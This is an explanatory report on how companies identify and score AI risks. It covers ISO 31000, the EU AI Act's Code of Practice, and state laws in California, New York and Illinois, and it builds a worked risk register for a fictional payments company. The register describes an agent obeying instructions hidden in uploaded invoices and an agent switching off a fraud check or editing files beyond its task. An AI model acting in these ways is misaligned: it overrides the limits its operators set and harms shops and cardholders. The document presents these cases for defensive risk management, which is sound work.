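# Cataloguing and scoring AI risks in companies, from misuse to loss of control

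## What a risk assessment is, and who must do one

In an AI risk assessment, a company works out what harm an AI system could do, judges how likely and how severe each harm would be, and decides whether it can accept the risk. Makers of aircraft and medical devices have worked this way for decades. AI companies adopted the practice recently and largely set their own rules for it. Since 2025, the European Union and several US states have legally required the largest developers to carry out parts of it.

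Suppose a developer, a company that trains AI models, has built an agent that carries out long tasks by itself with access to email, a browser and a company's files. The developer has to decide whether to release it, and an insurer then has to decide whether to let it settle small claims. If the insurer does, it becomes a deployer, a company that uses a model in a product or process. The developer has test results, but these are not an estimate of harm. The insurer has watched a successful demonstration, but that is weak evidence of how the agent will handle the thousandth claim. A risk assessment estimates the harm and compares it with a limit that the company wrote down beforehand. The limit has to come first because managers who have already seen the estimate can nearly always find a reason to accept it. A written assessment also gives outsiders something definite to dispute.

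### The basic terms

A risk is a possible harm, together with judgements of how likely it is and how severe it would be. Much of the recent law concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The harms include misuse, where a person deliberately causes harm with the help of an AI system, as when a fraudster gets an agent to forge repair invoices. They also include loss of control, where an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot readily correct or stop it. Even small incidents count as loss of control. For example, if an insurer's agent starts approving claims above its limit, and staff need two days to cut off its access to the payment system, the insurer has lost control of it for two days.

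A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is the risk that remains after them. A risk score, or rating, is a number or grade that represents the size of a risk, and it is hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes inherent or residual risk. Many scores use an ordinal scale, which ranks risks without measuring the distances between them, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. A risk matrix is a grid that combines a likelihood grade and a severity grade into one rating.

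### The stages of ISO 31000

The usual template for the procedure is ISO 31000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for managing any kind of risk in any organisation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) organises its survey of unsolved problems by the standard's stages, and *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares those stages with the safety policies of five AI developers.

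The company first sets the scope and context of the assessment, including which model it is assessing, with which tools, who will use it and for what purpose. It also sets risk criteria, which it will later use to judge whether a risk is significant. The simplest criterion is a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the company or a regulator has said in advance it will accept. Ziosi and colleagues cite an example from aviation in the 2025 memo: less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,155 years of continuous operation by a single aircraft. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, levels of model ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. These thresholds describe what a model can do rather than how often harm occurs, and developers rarely spell out how likely or how severe a harm they take that ability to imply.

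The next step is risk identification, in which the company finds and describes the sources of risk, the events they could lead to, the consequences and the controls already in place. It records each risk in a risk register, along with its cause, harm, safeguards, rating and owner. The insurer's register might have one entry for forged invoices and another for the agent's access to medical files.

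In risk analysis, the company tries to understand each risk well enough to assign it a level. AI developers rely heavily on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. These tests depend on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out the model's full ability, because too little effort can make a dangerous model look harmless. For misuse, developers often try to measure uplift, which is how much the system adds to what a person could already do without it. ISO 31000 defines analysis more broadly than testing, to include uncertainties, possible scenarios and the effectiveness of existing controls. It recommends using several complementary techniques where events are highly uncertain.

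The company then compares the level of risk with the criteria. ISO calls this stage risk evaluation, which is easily confused with the evaluations that developers run on models to provide evidence for the earlier analysis. After comparing, the company may leave things as they are, keep its existing controls, look into further safeguards or go back for more analysis. The last option is easy to forget when a launch date is near. Ziosi and colleagues found in their 2025 comparison that Anthropic's policy was one of the few that explicitly provided for it.

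Risk treatment means changing the risk by removing its source, lowering its likelihood or reducing its consequences. The insurer might cap the agent's payments at €500, or have a person approve each one. It then has to judge the risk again, since the safeguards may not have worked and may have introduced new problems. Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping continue through all of these stages. Under ISO 31000, top management, which sets the firm's priorities, is ultimately accountable for its risks.

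### Risk to the company and harm to others

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect may be good or bad. ISO also publishes ISO/IEC Guide 51 with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). This guide to including safety in standards defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A company can go through the same stages with each definition and reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

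Suppose the insurer's agent has a 1% chance each year of leaking the medical files of 10,000 customers, and a leak would cost the insurer €2 million in compensation and legal fees. The insurer's expected loss is €20,000 a year. If it buys a policy that covers €1.8 million of the €2 million, its expected loss falls to €2,000 a year, excluding the premium. A register that measures risk to the company's objectives would record a 90% fall, but the expected number of customers whose files leak would still be 100 a year.

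For this reason Ziosi and colleagues, in the 2026 survey, take the order of stages from ISO 31000 but the content from Guide 51, and they leave out treatments such as transferring or accepting a risk, which do not reduce harm. The new laws also focus on harm. The EU's AI Act defines risk through the probability and severity of harm. In defining a catastrophe, the Illinois statute on frontier models counts deaths, serious injuries and damage to property, and expressly excludes a fall in the value of equity. A company therefore cannot reuse the financial scores in its board's risk register as measures of harm when it reports to a regulator.

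OpenAI's policy, as the 2025 memo describes it, counts marginal risk, meaning the risk a model poses compared with some baseline. Illinois applies a similar idea by excluding risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This seems reasonable for any one product, but it makes the rating depend on the chosen baseline. If developers compare each new model with the models already on sale, many small increases can add up to a large risk that no single assessment recorded.

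### The European Union

The AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four obligations in Article 55(1): evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

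The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, gives the detailed guidance. Signing is voluntary, and providers may show compliance with the Act in other ways. According to the objectives at the start of Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, even full adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET says signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, whose English text is in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is the most detailed public specification of a frontier risk assessment that any government has endorsed. Its chairs drafted it on the assumption that it would cover only 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that the 10^25 presumption might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, since estimates pointed to hundreds of models above that threshold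 within a few years.

Every signatory must assess four specified systemic risks, whatever it thinks of their relevance:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or worse;
- loss of control, which the Code describes as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
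- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers.

The signatory adds to these any risks it finds in its own search under broader headings such as public health and fundamental rights. It then identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from identification. These steps match the ISO sequence under different names, but the criteria are in a standing document, the Framework, which the signatory must finalise at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. At a minimum, it must complete the full process before the model goes on the market. During development, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as an amount of training compute or a stage of user access.

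The analysis must end in an estimate of both probability and severity. Under the Code, a company may give this estimate as a "risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution, or in other adequate formats". The Code's examples range from a single word, "moderate" or "critical", to a grid of percentage ranges against ranges of damage in euros. Two developers with identical evidence could file "moderate" and "1–5% chance of €1–10 billion in damage", both in allowed formats, and a reader could not tell from the filings which model was more dangerous.

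The Code gives an adjective alone as an example of a risk estimate. But it also requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods", and its glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. A regulator might argue from this that a well-resourced laboratory must give more than an adjective, though the Code's own example would make that argument awkward.

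The Code also gives no rule for relating a company's estimates of risk to the tiers it uses to set limits. For each of the four specified risks, the company must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must define them "in terms of model capabilities", and may also include estimates of risk. A signatory must estimate how probable and how severe a harm is and take that estimate into account, but the limit it must not cross can be defined by capabilities alone. The Code does require a safety margin between the estimated risk and the accepted limit, to allow for error and change, and it forbids the company to proceed unless it has found the risks acceptable.

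The company explains all this in a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose AI. The report must give a detailed justification for going ahead and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The second requirement is sensible because the technology changes every few months. Independent external evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Articles 91 to 93). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

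None of this applies to the insurer, which has not trained a model. The Act's rules for deployers mainly concern high-risk AI systems, a legal category for uses such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness. Article 9 requires the provider of such a system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life, and Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies, to assess its effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The category includes the pricing of life and health insurance, so the insurer would have to check whether its claims agent is also included. It has time to check because the EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

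### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, state legislatures have been the first to act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026 and followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. Summaries of the assessments go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters. The law's scope is narrow, and the legislature acknowledged in its findings, included in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind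 the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same template and takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its substantive duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois law requires a risk assessment without specifying how to do one.

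The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's presumption threshold, and a large frontier developer as one with annual revenues above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

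The statute sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for likelihood. "Foreseeable and material" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a hundred thousand, and the developer has to decide which. The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up slowly. Large-scale manipulation, which every signatory of the EU Code must assess, is not among the three forms.

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must publish and comply with a framework describing how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The company sets these thresholds itself and may change them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment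 of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The Act does not require a score, a matrix or a probability.

From the same date, the Illinois Act also requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audit as the Act's most significant departure from the California and New York laws. Neither of those states has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework, as the law firm Akerman pointed out before the governor signed the Illinois bill. But the Illinois auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, including its own framework, so a developer that set its thresholds too high could pass by keeping to them. Akerman compares the approach to securities law, which requires disclosure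 and leaves buyers to judge the product.

The penalties are modest. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a structure that mirrors New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Because a company violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, a cautious lawyer has some reason to keep the framework's promises vague. The duty to publish the framework discourages vagueness if customers and journalists read it, but it is too early to know whether they will.

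### The voluntary standards

The documents that a company like the insurer is most likely to encounter are three others, none of them binding by itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes one of these, the AI Risk Management Framework, which divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that follows it records why it is developing the system, the system's specific features and requirements, who has a stake in it, and which features of its setting will matter. NIST also provides for profiles, which are versions of the framework adapted to a sector or use.

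ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard that covers how an organisation runs all its AI work, including risk management. ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000 to AI, and is the most relevant of the three to scoring. A company that adopts it should consider how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, determine the level of risk, keep its measurements consistent, and handle several risks that combine or follow one another. These are the right problems for anyone designing a score, but the standard leaves the solutions to each company.

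The standards apply to frontier developers indirectly, because the California and Illinois laws require a large developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards. These standards are starting to look dated, since they were written mainly for narrow AI, meaning systems built for one purpose, such as reading scans or scoring loan applications. A company that follows them starts from the intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Its capabilities depend on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the software around it, much of which the developer never sees. Ziosi and colleagues add in the 2026 survey that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

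Another difficulty is that standards change more slowly than frontier models. ISO reviews its standards every five years and IEC every three to twelve, while a frontier developer may release several models within one such period. The general standards also omit or barely cover practices that matter a good deal for frontier models. In a 2025 comparison, Ziosi and colleagues found that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address reporting serious incidents, and that risk management standards rarely include outside testing. ISO 31010 catalogues techniques for analysing risk, and other standards describe particular ones such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. But researchers have done little to establish how well these techniques work for frontier AI.

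Frontier developers should not ignore the standards. The stages carry over well enough, as the EU Code's four steps show, and the standards call for a statement of how likelihood and severity enter the rating, which developers' own policies tend to lack. The content of the standards fits badly, and it fits developers much worse than deployers. The insurer, as a deployer, knows what its agent is for, which systems it touches and whose money it handles, so it can provide most of what NIST and ISO ask for if the developer tells it enough about the model.

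The texts don't require companies to use a common score. The EU Code requires a company to estimate likelihood and severity and give its reasons, in nearly any format. The Illinois Act requires a company to set thresholds, assess its models against them and publish a summary of the result, but it doesn't prescribe a rating. The table shows the legal requirements as of October 2026.

| Duty | Who bears it | Must there be a score? | Who checks |
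|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risk (EU AI Act, Article 55, through the Code of Practice) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk that sign the Code | An estimate of probability and severity; the format is open | The AI Office; normally also independent external evaluators |
| Manage the risks of a high-risk system (EU AI Act, Article 9; from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | An estimate of risk; no set format | National authorities |
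| Publish a framework and share assessments of catastrophic risk (California SB 53) | Large frontier developers | No | No independent audit; summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Publish and update a safety plan (New York RAISE Act; from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | No | The attorney general; no independent audit |
| Publish a framework, comply with it and summarise assessments (Illinois SB 315; framework and audits from January 2028) | Large frontier developers | No; the company sets its own thresholds | An independent auditor every year; the attorney general |
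| Follow NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 23894 | Any organisation that chooses to | A level of risk under ISO/IEC 23894, by the company's own method | Nobody, unless the company invites an outside check |

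## Making the list of risks

A company can only score the risks that somebody has written down in its risk register. To build the register, the company inventories its AI systems, collects candidate risks from published lists, adds scenarios from its own business, merges duplicates and names an owner for each entry.

Suppose a payments company handles card payments for its customers, 20,000 online shops. It buys access to a frontier model and uses it to build an agent that answers the shops' questions, updates their records and fixes faults in the company's software. The agent therefore has write access to both the records and the code. Each shop's record includes the bank account that receives its takings and a payout delay, which is the number of days the company holds the money before paying it out. New shops wait 14 days, because a dishonest shop could otherwise charge stolen cards and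 withdraw the money before the cardholders complained.

### Systems, tools and permissions

The inventory should cover what the agent can read, what it can change, who can give it instructions and who can stop it. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) treats a system's use as the main determinant of its risks, and considers even a model's inherent faults in that context. A model that sometimes invents facts is a nuisance when it drafts a newsletter, but it can cost a shop money when it explains a payment deadline.

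The agent's permissions include whatever it could do after changing the rules that restrict it. For example, the company's software rejects any attempt to shorten the payout delay of a shop less than 90 days old, but that rule is a few lines of code, and the agent can edit code. An inventory could easily miss this and record that the agent cannot shorten the delay.

The inventory should also include the parts that other companies supply, such as the model, the cloud service that runs it and the software that extracts text from uploaded documents. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list such dependencies or to divide responsibility for the points where they connect. The payments company can at least record who is able to change each part without asking it.

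### Published lists

The AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain, is a good place to look for candidate risks. The repository, described in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), collects risks from existing frameworks, and by March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Its Domain Taxonomy sorts them by type of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as fraud, loss of privacy and overreliance. Its Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment.

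The repository is most useful as a check on narrower lists. Its frameworks covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20, so a company that copied its register from a single framework would typically miss most of the subdomains. Only 7% of the frameworks included multi-agent risks, such as collusion between agents or a failure that spreads from one agent to the next.

The repository does not record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether independent users would put a new risk in the same category. They also left out lists devoted to a single sector, so the payments company still needs its own industry's lists of fraud and money-laundering methods. The company should also note which version of the repository it searched, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) listed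 just over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks only three months earlier.

NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including invented answers, leaks of personal data and faults in suppliers' components. It suits a company whose system mainly produces text or images, but none of the twelve categories specifically covers an agent that exceeds its authority.

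The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, covers that gap with a top ten list for AI agents. It includes hijacked goals, misused tools and agents that go rogue. These are weaknesses in a system, so the company still has to work out who would be harmed if someone exploited them or the agent failed.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics that attackers use against AI systems. An engineer can check whether an attacker could use each tactic against the payments agent. However, a register built only from ATLAS would have no entry for wrong advice, because an agent can give a shop the wrong deadline without any attacker involved.

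Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include companies and civil society groups, has drafted a list of risks for boards, senior managers and investors. It published the list as its Corporate AI Risk Assessment Framework in May 2026 and was still collecting comments that summer. *Moving from Theory to Action in AI Risk Management* says the framework identifies the issues a company should assess and leaves the procedure to standards such as ISO's. The framework covers the whole company, its suppliers and its customers, and includes risks that arise when other organisations deploy AI. The payments company's board might use it to ask what happens when fraudsters get better agents than the company has. A company-wide framework like this is not designed to settle whether a particular agent should be able to edit the payout rules.

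Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) treats managing risk and disclosing it as distinct activities. It makes sense to keep the internal list of risks separate from the disclosure, because employees who expect investors to read every entry will write vaguer entries.

### The experts' ranking

A company cannot tell from any of these lists where to start. Several of the researchers behind the MIT repository therefore asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate its 24 subdomains (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so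 each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, an expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts did this first assuming that companies and governments would add no further AI-specific safeguards, and then assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These are the five risks with the highest average severity.

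| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5), no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

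Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic safeguards, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

The order within the top five means very little, since only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate first from fifth. The percentages are also doubtful. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts and have no record of accurate forecasting. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten, but a difference that large could determine whether a company launches a product or cancels it.

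The ranking also depends on what the experts were asked. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Both questions were about the whole world, and the payments company can't do much about a global risk like competition between developers, however dangerous it is.

The panel's ratings by sector are more useful to the company. The experts judged finance and insurance highly vulnerable to fraud, security flaws in AI systems and failures of AI system safety. The study's summary page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, includes payment processors in this sector. If the company's draft register had no entry in one of those areas, the company would have good reason to look again.

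### A usable entry

Suppose the register contains the line "Misalignment: high; owner: AI committee". An engineer can't test for this because it doesn't identify any behaviour. One manager rating it may be thinking of a rude chatbot, and another of a system that resists being switched off. The committee also can't close the entry, because no event is defined that would resolve it.

A usable entry begins with a cause and an event, the specific thing that goes wrong. It then traces the path from the event to a harm and identifies who would be harmed. Next, it lists the safeguards, each of which should interrupt the path at a specific point, and the evidence that they work. If nobody has tested a safeguard, the entry should note this.

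The owner should be one person with the authority to change the system or switch it off. A committee rarely works as an owner, since each member can assume that another is watching. The entry also needs a review date, and the owner should bring the review forward whenever the agent gets a new model, tool or permission. Ziosi and colleagues also recommend that the register document the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods used to find the risks, and every change to an entry.

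Companies can get ideas for safeguards from *AI Risk Mitigations*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's catalogue of 2,206 measures from 47 frameworks. These measures are proposals, and their inclusion is not evidence that they work or that anyone uses them.

### Six entries for the payments company

The test results in these entries are as fictional as the company.

| Entry | Cause and event | Path to harm, and who suffers it | Safeguards | Evidence | Owner and next review |
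|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | The agent can read every shop's record. It confuses two shops with similar names and sends one shop's record to the other. | The recipient sees the bank details and the names of shoppers, and can use them for scams. The first shop and its shoppers suffer. | A filter blocks messages that contain another shop's bank details. | The filter stopped 47 of 50 planted leaks. | Head of data protection; 1 December 2026 |
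| Fraud by a customer | A fraudster buys an established shop and persuades the agent to cut its payout delay to one day. | The fraudster charges stolen cards and withdraws the money before anyone complains. The cardholders suffer, and so does the company, which has to refund them. | The software refuses shorter delays for shops under 90 days old. The fraud team reviews sudden rises in sales. | Human help-desk staff saw 12 such attempts last year. Nobody has tested the agent. | Head of fraud; 1 November 2026 |
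| Hidden instructions | An attacker hides text in an invoice that a shop uploads. The agent obeys the text and changes the shop's bank account number. | The next payout goes to the attacker. The shop suffers. | The company emails the shop and holds the first payout to any new account for 48 hours. | The agent obeyed 3 of 200 planted documents. | Head of security; 1 November 2026 |
| Action beyond the authorised scope | Staff ask the agent to fix a fault that makes payments fail. It switches off the fraud check that rejects them, which nobody authorised. | Fraudulent payments go through until an engineer notices and restores the check. Cardholders and shops suffer. | An engineer must approve each change to the payment code. | The agent edited files outside its task in 4 of 300 trials. The engineers caught 3 of the 4. | Head of engineering; 1 November 2026 |
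| Wrong advice | The agent relies on an old help page. It tells a shop that it has 60 days to contest a disputed payment, when it has 20. | The shop misses the deadline and loses the money. Small shops suffer most. | Every answer links to the current help page. | Staff checked 400 answers and found 9 wrong, including 2 about deadlines. | Head of customer support; 1 December 2026 |
| Supplier's model update | The developer updates the model. The agent stops asking for confirmation before it changes a record. | Staff trust tests of the old version, so wrong changes reach live records. Shops and shoppers suffer. | The contract requires 30 days' notice of a new version. The company repeats its tests before it switches. | The company has not yet been through an update. | Product manager for the agent; 1 December 2026, or on notice of an update |

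Each entry is specific enough to dispute. The head of fraud, for instance, could point out that the 90-day rule doesn't stop a fraudster who buys an established shop, which leaves only the review of sudden rises in sales. The notice period in the update entry won't help if the developer considers a change too small to announce.

### Misuse and loss of control

A company should keep the entries on fraud and unauthorised action separate instead of merging them as "payment fraud involving the agent". Both can end with stolen money leaving through the payments system, but the company needs different information to judge each risk and different safeguards to reduce it.

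Misuse starts from a person's aim and resources, so the head of fraud has to ask who would want the payout delay cut, what an established shop costs to buy, how many people would try, and how much the agent adds to what they could already do by phoning the help desk. If a human employee would agree to the same request, the agent adds little, unless it lets the fraudster make a thousand requests in a night. If the company blocks one wording, fraudsters will try another, so last month's failure rate may be a poor guide to next month's.

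Loss of control, by contrast, starts from the system's tendencies, its permissions and the oversight around it. No one in that entry wants the fraud check switched off. The head of engineering has to find out how the agent behaves when a rule keeps it from finishing a task, which files it can edit, how closely engineers read the changes they approve, and how fast they can reverse one. Removing the agent's access to the payment code would work even if the company never learned why the agent behaved as it did, but checking customers' identities would not help.

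If an AI agent disables a fraud check and an engineer restores it within a minute, the event is an ordinary fault rather than loss of control. If the agent's change also stops the alarm that would have alerted the engineer, the fraud may continue for weeks. The entry should therefore record how long it takes to detect and reverse the change, as well as how often the agent exceeds its task.

Hidden instructions, which security specialists call prompt injection, combine features of both, because an attacker has an aim and the agent does something its operators did not authorise. The MIT Causal Taxonomy has an "Other" level for risks that arise from the interaction of humans and AI, or whose cause is unclear, and Slattery and colleagues put 21% of the risks they coded there. It would be a mistake for a company's register to force such an entry into one category, because the head of security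 needs to know what attackers would gain and how often the agent follows their instructions.

### What a system card can add

Developers often publish a system card when they release a model, which describes the model's intended uses and known limits, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. A deployer should read the card before finishing the register. If it reports that the model sometimes edits files outside its task, the payments company has a possible entry it might not have thought of. The card may also show which kinds of misuse the developer tested for and which uses the developer advises against.

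The payments company can't predict from the card how its agent will behave. The developer did not test the model with the company's instructions, records and permissions, and a deployer may give the model better tools than it had in the tests. Ziosi and colleagues found that many frontier developers' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and tends to do, and cover how it is connected and used less systematically. Public reports of safety tests also often lack detail. If a developer reported that its model obeyed hidden instructions 1% of the time, the company would have a reason to run the test with planted invoices, but it could not copy the 1% into its register.

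A card also describes a particular version, so before relying on it, the company should ask the developer whether it covers the version being bought, what notice the company will get of changes, and whether the developer will say what changed. Even a complete card would not cover the 48-hour hold on payouts or the engineer's approval, because these belong to the deployer.

### Duplicates and broad categories

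Different teams often record the same risk under different names. At the payments company, the lawyers might list the leak between two shops with similar names as "privacy breach", the security team as "data exposure" and customer support as "wrong record sent". If each entry gets a score, the company counts the same harm three times. It should merge entries when the same cause leads to the same harm by the same path, but keep them separate when the causes need different safeguards, even if the harm is identical.

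Some overlap remains under this rule, because a hidden instruction could also make the agent leak a record. The company can remove the overlap by limiting the data-leak entry to mistakes and listing every attack made through a document under "hidden instructions". The entry for the supplier's update needs a similar limit, since a new model could make all five other risks worse. If those five entries describe the version the company has tested, the update entry should cover only the additional harm from a change that the tests have not yet caught.

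Risk categories also overlap in expert studies. In the Delphi study, "weapons and cyberattacks" covered people deliberately using AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covered harm from an AI system's abilities, whether through misuse, misaligned goals or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Adding the two catastrophe figures, 21.5% and 21.0%, would count that scenario twice.

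Another problem is that broad categories hide how the harm happens. The MIT subdomain for fraud and manipulation includes student plagiarism, impersonation for money and creating humiliating sexual images. That is reasonable in a database meant to cover everything, but no single safeguard would do much about all three. A company that copies the category's name into its register still has to write an entry for each specific risk.

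### Risks that no list contains

A register compiled from published lists contains only risks that other people have already thought of. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning that taxonomies can seem more complete than they are. They describe several methods from older industries for a more open-ended search, most of which need little more than a few informed people and an afternoon.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the group takes each thing the system is meant to do and applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less". For the task of changing a shop's bank account, "no" might suggest that the agent reports a change it never made. "More" might suggest that it changes the account for every shop with the same owner, and "less" that it changes the account number but not the account holder's name, so the bank rejects the payout. All three failures can happen without an attacker,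 and none is among the six entries.

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is looser and uses prompts about things like timing and amounts to raise questions such as "What if two copies of the agent edit the same record at once?" In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts divide the system into parts and consider how each could fail. A fishbone diagram works backwards from an outcome, such as 500 shops going unpaid for three days, to its possible causes.

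These methods suit systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour, which general-purpose models lack. The fishbone diagram in particular handles circular causes badly. For example, staff may approve an AI agent's changes faster because it has been reliable, which lets more of its rare errors through. Ziosi and colleagues describe a newer approach that works through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and traces how each could lead to harm.

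The company can also search the AI Incident Database for earlier cases of fraud or privacy loss, because it labels incidents with categories from the MIT repository. However, a program assigned the labels automatically, and the scheme is provisional. Such databases largely depend on voluntary reports, and the incidents in them may be the ones that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe.

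A company can also roughly estimate how many risks it has missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same calculation to estimate the number of undiscovered faults. Suppose two teams at the payments company search separately, and one finds 30 risks and the other 24, with 18 on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. Together the teams found 36, so about four are missing.

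The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every risk is equally easy to find, but neither is likely to be true. Two teams that have read the same published lists will tend to find the same risks and overlook the same ones, which makes the estimate too low. The company can improve the estimate by giving one team no list and by including people who don't work on the agent, such as a fraud investigator or a shop owner. After launch, it should record how many incidents match no entry in the register. If 8 of the first 20 match none, it needs to search for risks again before it refines any scores.

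## Scoring by likelihood and severity

Many companies score the entries in a risk register with a risk matrix, usually five by five. They grade each entry from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity, multiply the two grades and look up the colour assigned to the product. In the petroleum industry, according to the trade magazine JPT, green means that the risk is acceptable, yellow that the company should monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red that the company must reduce it. The company then grades each entry again with its safeguards in place, which gives the entry a residual score alongside the original, inherent one.

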